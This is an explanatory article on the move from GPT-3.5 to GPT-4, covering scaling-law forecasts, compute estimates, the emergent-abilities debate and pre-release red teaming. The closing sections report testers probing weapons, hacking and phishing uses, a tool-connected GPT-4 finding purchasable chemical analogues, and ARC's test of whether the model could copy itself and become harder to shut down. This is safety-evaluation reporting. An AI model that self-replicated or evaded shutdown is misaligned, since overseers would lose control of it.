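# The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

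## Model generations and how a jump is recognised

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 as the successor to the GPT-3.5 models, one of which had run ChatGPT since November 2022. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, while GPT-4 scored around the top 10%. This contrast made the step famous, and people still usually cite it when they say that a whole generation of AI arrived at once.

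"Generation" is a loose term here, taken from the numbers in product names. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) traces how much the products behind those numbers have changed. GPT-3, from 2020, was a text-completion engine with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and users had to guide it with examples and careful formatting. With GPT-3.5, they could simply state what they wanted. GPT-5 is a system of several models with a router that picks one for each request. A generation-scale step is the gain in ability from one major numbered model to the next, and people came to judge later releases against the step to GPT-4.

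### How a language model is made

OpenAI makes such a model in two stages. The first and more expensive stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one in two, about 1.39 if it was one in four, and zero if the model was certain of the right token. The average penalty is the model's loss, and training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

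Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute generally lowers a model's loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of training compute, and OpenAI used one to forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models.

A long training run also produces checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Each is a working model that the company can test, train further, release or keep in storage, so there may be many models between any two that the public sees.

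A freshly pretrained model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In its launch announcement for GPT-4, OpenAI said the base model needs careful prompting even to respond to a question with an answer. Post-training then makes the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In 2022 that mainly meant reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI (2022) described when it launched ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both user and assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then adjusted the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores.

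Developers compare the results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. How much each stage of training contributes depends on the benchmark. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base GPT-4 and the post-trained GPT-4 did equally well on average, so OpenAI credited the exam results mostly to pretraining. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell facts from appealing falsehoods, the base GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 was far ahead only after post-training.

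### The GPT-3.5 family

"GPT-3.5" is the name of a family of models. In an online index for researchers, since removed, OpenAI defined it as a series trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Bommarito and Katz (2022) quote the definition in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*. The name first became public in that index. Until then, developers who paid to use the model text-davinci-002 could not have known that it was no longer GPT-3. The labels remained confusing even afterwards. VentureBeat (2022) placed text-davinci-003 in both the "GPT-3 family" and the "GPT-3.5 series" in a single sentence.

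Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, reconstructed the family tree from OpenAI's documentation. With the first ChatGPT added, it looks like this:

| Model | Public release | How OpenAI made it |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | Pretraining on text and code; the base of the family |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | code-davinci-002 plus training on human-written examples and highly rated model answers |
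| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | An improved text-davinci-002, with reinforcement learning from human comparisons |
| ChatGPT (first version) | 30 November 2022 | A GPT-3.5 model plus RLHF on conversations |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 1 March 2023 | A version tuned for chat, at a tenth of text-davinci-003's price |

The model underneath ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT's release. Much of the difference between models in the family comes from post-training. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022) reported that when text-davinci-003 came out, the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike said people preferred its answers even though it was not "fundamentally more capable" than the underlying base model. Leike added that aligning it had taken very little compute compared with pretraining.

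Ye and colleagues tested two GPT-3 models and four GPT-3.5 models on 21 datasets covering nine language-understanding tasks, and found that performance did not improve steadily with each new model. On one task, judging whether a laptop review was positive or negative about a particular feature, the oldest GPT-3.5 model, code-davinci-002, scored highest. With no worked examples in the prompt, it got about 93% right, compared with 86% for text-davinci-002, 84% for text-davinci-003 and 86% for gpt-3.5-turbo. On other tasks, such as tagging parts of speech, text-davinci-003 did best. These comparisons are rough, because the team tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 items per dataset and the two newest models on all of them. That difference could account for a gap of a few points, but probably not the nine points between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

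The size of the step to GPT-4 depends on which GPT-3.5 model is the starting point. The bar exam allows a fairly clean comparison, because Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, gave the same multiple-choice section to several models. An early GPT-4 answered 75.7% correctly, an early version of ChatGPT 49.2%, and text-davinci-003 45.1%. The step is therefore 26.5 points from ChatGPT and 30.6 from text-davinci-003. It is 41.5 points from text-davinci-001, a GPT-3 model that scored 34.2%. The starting model matters more within single subjects. In contract law, GPT-4 led ChatGPT by about 40 points and text-davinci-003 by about 51, while in civil procedure, criminal law and torts, ChatGPT scored lower than text-davinci-003.

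The testing method matters about as much as the choice of GPT-3.5 model. In December 2022 Bommarito and Katz reported 50.3% for text-davinci-003, five points above its later score. The earlier number came from the best combination of prompt and settings on an older practice exam, while the later one was an average over runs on a newer exam. This five-point difference is larger than the gap between text-davinci-003 and the early ChatGPT. The step on the bar exam is still there, since the gap is 25 points or more whichever GPT-3.5 model one picks. On a test where the gap is small, a five-point difference could decide whether there is a step at all.

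OpenAI's score tables label the comparison column only "GPT-3.5". The exam table uses the post-trained GPT-4 and the academic benchmark table uses the base model, but the label doesn't indicate whether both tables use the same GPT-3.5 model. The comparison is also now hard to rerun. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, and its *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists only that model as still available and labels it "legacy".

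### Measuring a discontinuity

A big gain is not necessarily a break with what came before. If a field moves fast, a large step may be just what the trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* set out to learn how common real breaks are in the history of technology, partly to judge how likely they are in AI. The research group's measure, laid out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, converts a gain into time. It asks how many years the earlier trend would have needed to deliver the same progress, and subtracts the years that actually went by:

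discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ (earlier yearly rate) − years since the last value

In an invented example, the best model on a benchmark scored 40 points in 2019 and 46 in 2021, a rate of 3 points a year. In 2022 a new model scored 70. The 24-point gain would have taken 8 years at the old rate but took 1, so the discontinuity is 7 years.

Small changes in the assumptions change that answer considerably. Had the 2021 score been 44, the earlier rate would have been 2 points a year, the gain 26 points, and the discontinuity 13 − 1 = 12 years. If the original scores are instead treated as exponential growth, going from 40 to 46 in two years is growth of about 7.2% a year. At that rate, going from 46 to 70 takes about 6 years, which leaves a discontinuity of 5 years. AI Impacts researchers judged whether a straight line or an exponential fitted better, and favoured the exponential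 in doubtful cases.

For a jump of a given size, a longer wait beforehand makes the discontinuity smaller. If the invented benchmark had stayed at 46 from 2021 until 2029 and then jumped to 70, the jump would look dramatic on a chart, but the formula would give zero because eight years' worth of progress would have taken eight years.

AI Impacts called a discontinuity substantial if it equalled ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equalled a hundred. It excluded points with fewer than two earlier values to set a trend, and points where it suspected that earlier data were missing. It called a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly departed from an established trend, since a new point can easily miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data. Among 37 technological trends, the group found ten events that were both large and robust. It had looked for likely cases, so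 the share among technologies in general is presumably lower.

This method doesn't fit language models well. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the trend before GPT-4 is short, and in such a young field a lead of a year or two would be worth knowing about even though it falls far below the ten-year threshold. Dating the progress is also difficult. AI Impacts plots the best result known at each date, and when it knows only that progress happened within some period, it dates the progress to the end of that period. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and published its scores in March 2023. The choice of date changes the number of years to subtract, and unpublished models in between would change the trend itself.

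Whether a jump was surprising is a separate question. Bommarito and Katz wrote in December 2022 that a language model might well pass the multiple-choice bar exam within 0 to 18 months, and GPT-4 passed it less than three months later. They had seen scores rise from one GPT model to the next, but they also cited anecdotes about GPT-4, so their forecast is only partial evidence that the earlier trend made this result predictable.

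### Four meanings of "jump"

People who argue about whether GPT-4 was a jump often mean different kinds of jump, which may be between training runs, between public releases, in test scores, or in what people noticed. The following sections cover these in that order.

A comparison between training runs sets one finished model against another, regardless of what the public knew at the time. OpenAI called GPT-3.5 a first "test run" of a training system it had rebuilt from scratch, and produced GPT-4 with the same system some months later. In this comparison, a jump would be a gain larger than expected from the extra compute. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate how much more compute it used.

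Companies choose when to release their models to the public. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out 104 days apart, and gpt-3.5-turbo was 13 days old when GPT-4 replaced it at the top of OpenAI's range. If a company holds a model back or skips a version, its next release looks like a bigger advance even if the pace of research has not changed.

The size of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 depends on the test. In OpenAI's published exam results, the bar exam rank rose by about 80 percentile points, while the score on the writing section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, stayed at 4 out of 6. A pass mark can also turn a difference in scores into the difference between failing and passing. GPT-3.5 got 213 of 400 points on the full bar exam and GPT-4 got 298. According to Katz and colleagues, 266 is enough to pass in New York.

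Public recognition of advances has only loosely matched changes in the technology. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted, the highest guess in a staff bet at OpenAI was that 100,000 people would try ChatGPT in its first week, but a million did within five days. Yet Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that it came from the same language model as an earlier OpenAI product, InstructGPT, and that the team had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance. With GPT-4, people could instead overlook a real improvement. OpenAI warned at the launch that in casual conversation the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle", and that it appeared only when a task was complex enough.

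## Training GPT-4 and predicting its performance, 2021 to August 2022

GPT-4 came out of a project to rebuild OpenAI's entire "deep learning stack", the software that splits a training run across many chips and keeps them in step. OpenAI wrote at the launch that it had rebuilt the stack over the previous two years and had designed a supercomputer for this work with Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. The two companies had been partners since 2019. Nidhi Chappell, Microsoft's head of product for Azure high-performance computing and AI, said in the company's account of the collaboration that researchers wanted to train bigger models for longer, so the infrastructure had to be very large and run reliably for a long time.

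OpenAI found and fixed bugs through the GPT-3.5 "test run" in early 2022. The run also led the company to improve what it called its theoretical foundations, though it gave no further detail. OpenAI described the GPT-4 run that followed as "unprecedentedly stable" by its own standards.

OpenAI also intended the rebuild to make training predictable. A developer has to choose many settings before a run, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. With a small model, the developer can train many versions and keep the settings that work best. OpenAI considered such tuning infeasible for a run as large as GPT-4's, so it wanted methods that behaved the same way at every scale, which would let it predict the results of a large run from small ones. It could then check the large run against those forecasts. If GPT-4's loss had ended up well above the forecast, something would probably have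 gone wrong.

### What OpenAI withheld and what outsiders estimate

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, and that it accepts both images and text. The training data came from public sources, such as the internet, and from licensed material, and most of it dated from before October 2021. OpenAI withheld the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute, how it built the dataset and the training method.

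OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason, because the company did not want rivals to copy the model quickly. He said safety would become a reason for secrecy later, as models became capable of serious harm. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the AI company Nomic AI, complained that the 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. OpenAI said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how much to publish.

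The compute figures are therefore estimates. The research group Epoch AI puts GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Compute-intensive models*, a database table that appears to come from the same group, gives 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the model above | Confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | – | Confident |
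| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 | Speculative |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 | Speculative or Likely, depending on the table |

Epoch AI's *Estimation* page defines the labels numerically. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. For "Likely" the factor is 10, and for "Speculative" it is 31.

When a model's size and data are public, Epoch AI prefers to estimate the number of operations used in training as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. OpenAI has not published these figures for GPT-4, so Epoch AI instead multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, relying on secondhand reports for the details. Its database entry lists 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Each can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations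 a second, and large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of the maximum. At those rates, the chips would need between 62 and 104 days to reach 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If this is right, OpenAI started the run between mid-April and the end of June 2022.

The entry also gives a 90% range for GPT-4 of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, much narrower than one would expect from its "Speculative" label. A statement by the company Inflection allows one rough outside check. Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, and Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least the 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the company had reported for the model's predecessor. On that assumption, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little above the central estimate and well inside the range.

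The compute estimate for GPT-3.5 is much less certain. Its parameter count is also uncertain. A Microsoft paper gave 175 billion, but its authors reportedly retracted it because they did not know the number. Taken literally, the "Speculative" label on the compute estimate allows anything from a quarter of GPT-3's compute to almost four times GPT-4's, though neither extreme is plausible for a test run that came between the two models. If the GPT-3.5 estimate is correct, GPT-4 used between 3 and 17 times as much compute, given the range of GPT-4's own estimate. The comparison with GPT-3 is more reliable. GPT-4 used about 68 times GPT-3's compute by the central estimates, and between 26 and 142 times across GPT-4's range. It also used about eight times as much as Google's PaLM, a well-documented model from April 2022 that used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

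On these estimates, training compute rose about eightfold from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and about eightfold again from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, trained GPT-3.5 in early 2022 and finished GPT-4 that August, so the first increase took most of two years and the second took about six months. Applying AI Impacts' formula to compute and assuming exponential growth puts GPT-4 a little over a year ahead of the earlier trend. That result depends on just two earlier points, one of them speculative, so it is only a rough indication that OpenAI scaled up unusually fast in 2022.

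### Forecasting the loss

OpenAI made its first forecast with a scaling law of this form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute and L(C) is the final loss. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove. Some loss must remain because text is not fully predictable. For example, even an excellent model cannot always predict whether a programmer will name a variable "total" or "sum". The term aC^b is the rest of the loss, which shrinks as C grows because b is negative.

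OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured each model's loss on OpenAI's internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data so that a model could not score well by memorising the text. It chose loss because loss fluctuates less than other measures as compute changes. It fitted the constants a, b and c to the results and calculated the loss at GPT-4's compute. It made this forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results from the run.

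An example with invented numbers shows how such a forecast can work. Set GPT-4's compute to 1, and suppose three small models gave these losses:

| Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Loss | Drop from the model above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2.991 | – |
| 0.00001 | 2.581 | 0.410 |
| 0.0001 | 2.256 | 0.325 |

The second drop is 0.79 times the first. Under the formula, this ratio stays the same for every tenfold increase in compute, so the next four drops would be 0.258, 0.205, 0.163 and 0.129. Subtracting them from 2.256 gives a forecast of 1.50 for GPT-4. If the drops continued forever, the loss would approach 1.0, which is c. In a formula without c, the whole loss would shrink by the same proportion each time, and fitting that formula to the last two models would give a forecast of 1.32.

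If Epoch AI's estimate is right, one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute is 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1/150 of what GPT-3 used. The models used to forecast GPT-4's loss were therefore all far smaller than GPT-3, which OpenAI had published in 2020, and did not include GPT-3.5.

OpenAI reported that the formula predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy" and published a chart with GPT-4 on the fitted line. It did not publish the formula's constants or the size of the error. OpenAI published the forecast only in March 2023, together with the result, so outsiders have to trust its account of when it made the forecast.

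Even a correct loss forecast does not directly predict what a model can do. In the invented example, a fall in loss from 2.256 to 1.50 means that the typical probability assigned to the right next token rises from about 10% to about 22%, but we can't tell from this whether the model can write a working program.

### Forecasting coding ability

OpenAI therefore tried to forecast performance on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short functions in the programming language Python. A model can attempt each problem many times, and its pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI found that this approximate relationship held:

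−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

E stands for the average over a chosen set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The left side is the same kind of penalty as the loss, but for a whole program instead of a single token. A problem the model solves every time adds zero, and one it solves once in a hundred attempts adds 4.6.

The formula also can't cover problems that a model never solved, because the logarithm of zero is infinite and a single such problem would make the average infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six "buckets" according to how well smaller models did on them.

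For this prediction, the small models used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before the run. It published the chart for the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI said the predictions were almost as accurate for four of the other five buckets, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI didn't explain why, but the formula may have contributed. Unlike the loss formula, it has no constant term, so it implies that enough compute would bring the pass rate to 100%. If a model keeps making a few careless mistakes however much compute it has, the shortfall would show most clearly on the easiest problems.

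The formula describes a smooth curve, but pass rates can still rise steeply. OpenAI did not publish α and k, so take α = 0.4 and k = 0.3 purely as an illustration, again with GPT-4's compute set to 1:

| Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | αC^(−k) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.34 | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 3.18 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 1.59 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 67% |

Each number in the last column is e to the power of minus the number in the middle column, so 0.40 becomes e^(−0.40), or 0.67. Every tenfold increase in compute halves the middle column, which is the same as taking the square root of the pass rate. The square root of 0.04 is 0.20, and the square root of 0.20 is 0.45. Small pass rates therefore grow many times over, while large ones have little room to grow. From one row to the next, the pass rate rises by about 4, 16, 25 and 22 percentage points.

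These pass rates are geometric averages, which give more weight to failures than ordinary averages do. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the ordinary average is 50% and the geometric average is 30%, so the formula does not directly predict an overall HumanEval score. The illustrative constants give 67%, which matches GPT-4's published score on the full benchmark only by coincidence.

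On the same invented curve, the gap between two public models depends on how much compute separates them. At an eighth of GPT-4's compute, roughly where the estimates place GPT-3.5, the pass rate would be 47%, so the step to GPT-4 would be 20 points. If GPT-4 had used only 3.2 times GPT-3.5's compute, the step would be 10 points, and if it had used 17 times as much, 28 points. Someone who saw only the two models' pass rates would see a sudden jump, even though the curve rises smoothly between them.

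Forecasting across such a large gap in compute is still difficult, because small errors in k build up. Suppose the small models correctly establish a pass rate of 4% at one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for GPT-4 would be 57% with k = 0.25 and 75% with k = 0.35. The successful forecasts are therefore evidence that OpenAI's training system behaved regularly. On the loss and on most of the coding problems OpenAI tested, GPT-4 was about as good as its compute predicted, so its gains there were no larger than the extra compute would explain.

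### What OpenAI did not predict

OpenAI published no advance forecasts of GPT-4's exam results. Its report describes forecasts for the loss on one codebase and for part of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and says the company planned to register predictions for a wider range of abilities before future training runs. Performance on individual HumanEval problems sometimes got worse with scale. OpenAI suspected that its prediction formula held for every problem in the benchmark, but could not test this on problems that small models almost never solved.

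The company named one kind of task on which performance remained hard to predict. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and one of the winners was "hindsight neglect". In this task, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and the outcome. Suppose a person had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, took the bet and won. The decision was still bad, because such a bet loses $89 on average. The prompt starts with worked examples in which good bets happen to win and bad ones to lose. A model can learn from these to judge bets by their outcomes, and so get the last one wrong.

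Accuracy on this task fell as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore have given the wrong direction. OpenAI pointed to a similar recent result by Wei and colleagues. The comparison was less controlled than the one behind the loss forecast, for which OpenAI had trained a series of models by GPT-4's own method. The smaller models in this chart included ada, babbage and curie, which OpenAI offered to paying developers, so some of the change may come from differences in training rather than scale.

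### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were already arguing about sudden changes of this kind. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if they are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly beyond a certain scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports their criterion for tasks where the prompt contains a few worked examples, which is that performance is no better than random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. Its examples include reasoning in several steps, translation and specialised coding tasks. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), much of the early evidence came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. If such abilities are common, tests on small models cannot show what a large one will be able to do, which matters for both safety and planning.

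Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the way researchers keep score. Many benchmarks give credit only for a fully correct answer. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then that probability to the tenth power:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
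|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the left column, but on a chart of the right column the ability seems to appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the argument that the same models follow a smooth, predictable curve when researchers measure the loss or the probability of each token.

OpenAI's coding forecast fits this argument well. A program either works or fails, so an ability might seem to appear suddenly on HumanEval, yet the logarithm of the pass rate followed a smooth curve. Measuring that curve required many attempts at each problem. In the invented coding example, the smallest model had a pass rate of 0.2%. If it tried 100 problems once each, it would most likely fail all of them, and an evaluator would conclude that it could not code at all. With a thousand attempts at each problem, OpenAI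 could detect the model's small ability and extrapolate from it.

The forecast is much less informative about the hardest problems, because OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest and any that some model never solved. A new ability would have been most surprising on those problems. The result shows that an ability already detectable in small models can grow predictably, but not whether every ability of a large model is detectable in small ones.

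The survey also raises the question of whether an ability is still emergent if it appears suddenly under pass-or-fail scoring but grows smoothly under a finer measure. The answer depends on what one wants to know. For someone who needs a program that runs, the pass-or-fail result matters most, and a rise from 4% to 67% changes what the model is good for. A forecaster cares more about whether a smooth measure exists and whether anyone can find it before training the large model. Schaeffer and colleagues made a strong case that such a measure often exists, but finding one after training is easier than choosing the right one in advance.

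*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that a smooth measure needs a sensible baseline. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing is right 25% of the time. If a model's probability of giving the right answer rises from 5% to 20%, a smooth measure records a large improvement, but the model still does worse than guessing, so the smooth curve does not mean that it has partly mastered the task.

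The same work quotes a more direct challenge from Du and colleagues, who related abilities to a model's pretraining loss. They concluded that emergent abilities appear when the loss reaches a tipping point, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate" it. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. It is sensible to use loss instead of model size, because a small model trained on more data can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. But the definition does not require a sudden change, so an ability that grew gradually could also qualify, depending on how much of it a model must show to count as having it.

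If Du and colleagues are right about tipping points, their view is still compatible with OpenAI's accurate loss forecast. In the invented loss example, suppose an ability appears once the loss falls to 1.8. According to the formula, a model reaches that loss with about 0.9% of GPT-4's compute, so a developer who knew the threshold could work out when to expect the ability. But the threshold is hard to learn before any model has crossed it, so a company could predict its next model's loss almost exactly and still not know which abilities the model would have.

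Lu and colleagues, whom *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also quotes, argued instead that supposedly emergent abilities result from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. This objection bears directly on Wei and colleagues' evidence, because their criterion relied on prompts with examples. The seemingly separate new abilities could be a single general one that improves with scale and helps on many tasks. That would leave far fewer surprises, but we would still need to explain how in-context learning itself develops and whether it does so gradually.

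Whether abilities emerge suddenly was still an open question in October 2026, and *Agentic Large Language Models* presented the suddenness as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* calls for much larger experiments with models that increase gradually in size. OpenAI had such a series leading up to GPT-4 but published only a few charts of the results. GPT-4's BIG-bench results could not be used to answer the question either, because OpenAI left them out of its report after discovering that parts of the benchmark had accidentally got into the training data.

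## The months between training and release, August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model. It kept GPT-4 secret during that time, but its staff, people at Microsoft, outside testers and some paying customers all used versions of it. From early February 2023, people with access to the preview of Microsoft's new Bing search engine also used a version of it, although Microsoft had not yet said which model Bing ran on.

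| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4, starts recruiting outside testers and gives at least one customer a private preview |
| Late summer 2022 | Microsoft's chief scientist attends a demonstration at the company's headquarters |
| September 2022 | OpenAI demonstrates its model to Bill Gates on a biology exam |
| 2022, month uncertain | Microsoft tests a version of GPT-4 in Bing in India, according to later reports and testimony |
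| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 |
| Early February 2023 | Microsoft opens the new Bing, which runs on an early GPT-4 |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI's staff run adversarial tests on the launch version |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Microsoft confirms in the same week that Bing has been using it |

### The first outside users

Nathan Labenz, whose company Waymark was an OpenAI customer, describes in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023) getting access by email one evening in August 2022. The email offered a "private preview" of a model that was much better at writing, answering questions, summarising and coding, and that needed less careful prompting. Within hours Labenz wrote that he was using it instead of a search engine. In a customer interview, OpenAI staff asked whether the model could be useful in knowledge work, and he answered that he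 already preferred it to going to a human doctor. The staff said it was definitely stronger than earlier models, but those had not been good enough to break through, and the staff weren't sure this one would be either.

Labenz is an enthusiast who told OpenAI that, for most people, it had created superintelligence, which is a reason to discount his rating of the model somewhat. He also published the story more than a year later, just after OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman. But if his account of the interview is right, OpenAI did not yet know in August that GPT-4 would be a successful product.

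Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had been meeting the OpenAI team since 2016. In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, he recalls challenging the team in mid-2022 to produce an AI that could pass the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, a test for American high-school students, without specific training on the questions. He expected this to take two or three years. In September he watched the model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and it then did very well on the open-ended ones.

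This story is a poor measure of OpenAI's speed, though people often tell it as one. GPT-4 was probably in training, or about to be, when Gates set the challenge, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the run's dates. GPT-3.5 might also have met the challenge. In the exam table OpenAI published in March 2023, it scores 4 out of 5 on AP Biology, a comfortable pass, and GPT-4 scores 5.

Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had wide access to its technology, but some experts at Microsoft who had followed OpenAI's progress doubted that the technology would make much difference. They included Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist. According to *Still Hellbent on Domination*, a magazine feature on Microsoft, Teevan first saw GPT-4 at a demonstration in late summer 2022. Microsoft's researchers also studied an early version of GPT-4 for the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*.

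If Labenz is right, OpenAI's own board was less well informed. After about two months of testing, he took his safety worries to a board member. She had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was strong, but she had not used it.

### Outside expert testing

OpenAI called its outside testing "red teaming", a security term for a structured attempt to find a system's flaws by thinking like an attacker. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks, the company began recruiting testers in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, from fields such as chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledged that the group leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably affected which risks they looked for.

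The testers worked with a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, which the system card calls GPT-4-early, and later with versions that had some of the safety training. They found it hard to get the relevant behaviour out of the base model, so they did not use it. The system card calls the released version GPT-4-launch.

Labenz asked to join the red team and says he spent two months working 80 hours a week on it. He thought the project was poor. He counted only about 30 participants, half of them actively involved, and most had little skill at prompting. OpenAI gave them little guidance, and he thought people kept underestimating the model because their prompts stopped it from reasoning step by step. His count may be consistent with OpenAI's, since he left in the autumn and the company's figure covers the whole period up to March.

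OpenAI removed Labenz after learning that he had discussed the model with people outside the company. By then he had told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because the good would far outweigh the bad, but that the company did not have the model under control. He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions the model had to meet before release, and says he got no answer.

After the launch, another tester, Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that this kind of testing had to go further (Marketplace, *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*). Some testers found the model hard to corrupt. One told the Financial Times (2023) that they had tried, as a queer person, to get it to recommend conversion therapy. The model kept resisting, even when the tester posed as someone religious or from the American South.

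Testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was easier access to public but hard-to-find information, especially for people with no scientific training. But GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, and longer ones were more likely to contain errors. Testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.

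The results on hacking were similarly mixed. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the program was short enough to fit in the prompt, but it was bad at building working exploits for them. It wrote convincing fraudulent emails once a tester gave it background on the target.

OpenAI paid Andrew White, a chemical engineer, to be one of its chemistry testers, according to the University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023). The system card describes an experiment in which an unnamed tester connected GPT-4 to tools that could search the scientific literature, look up molecules, propose modified versions of a compound and check whether a supplier sold it. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the combined system found similar chemicals that were for sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address. The drug was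 harmless for this purpose, but OpenAI noted that the same steps could turn up substitutes for a dangerous compound. Tests of GPT-4 without such tools could therefore miss some of what it made possible.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread on its own, and found that it could not. ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. It then assessed whether such a program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, copy itself and become harder to shut down.

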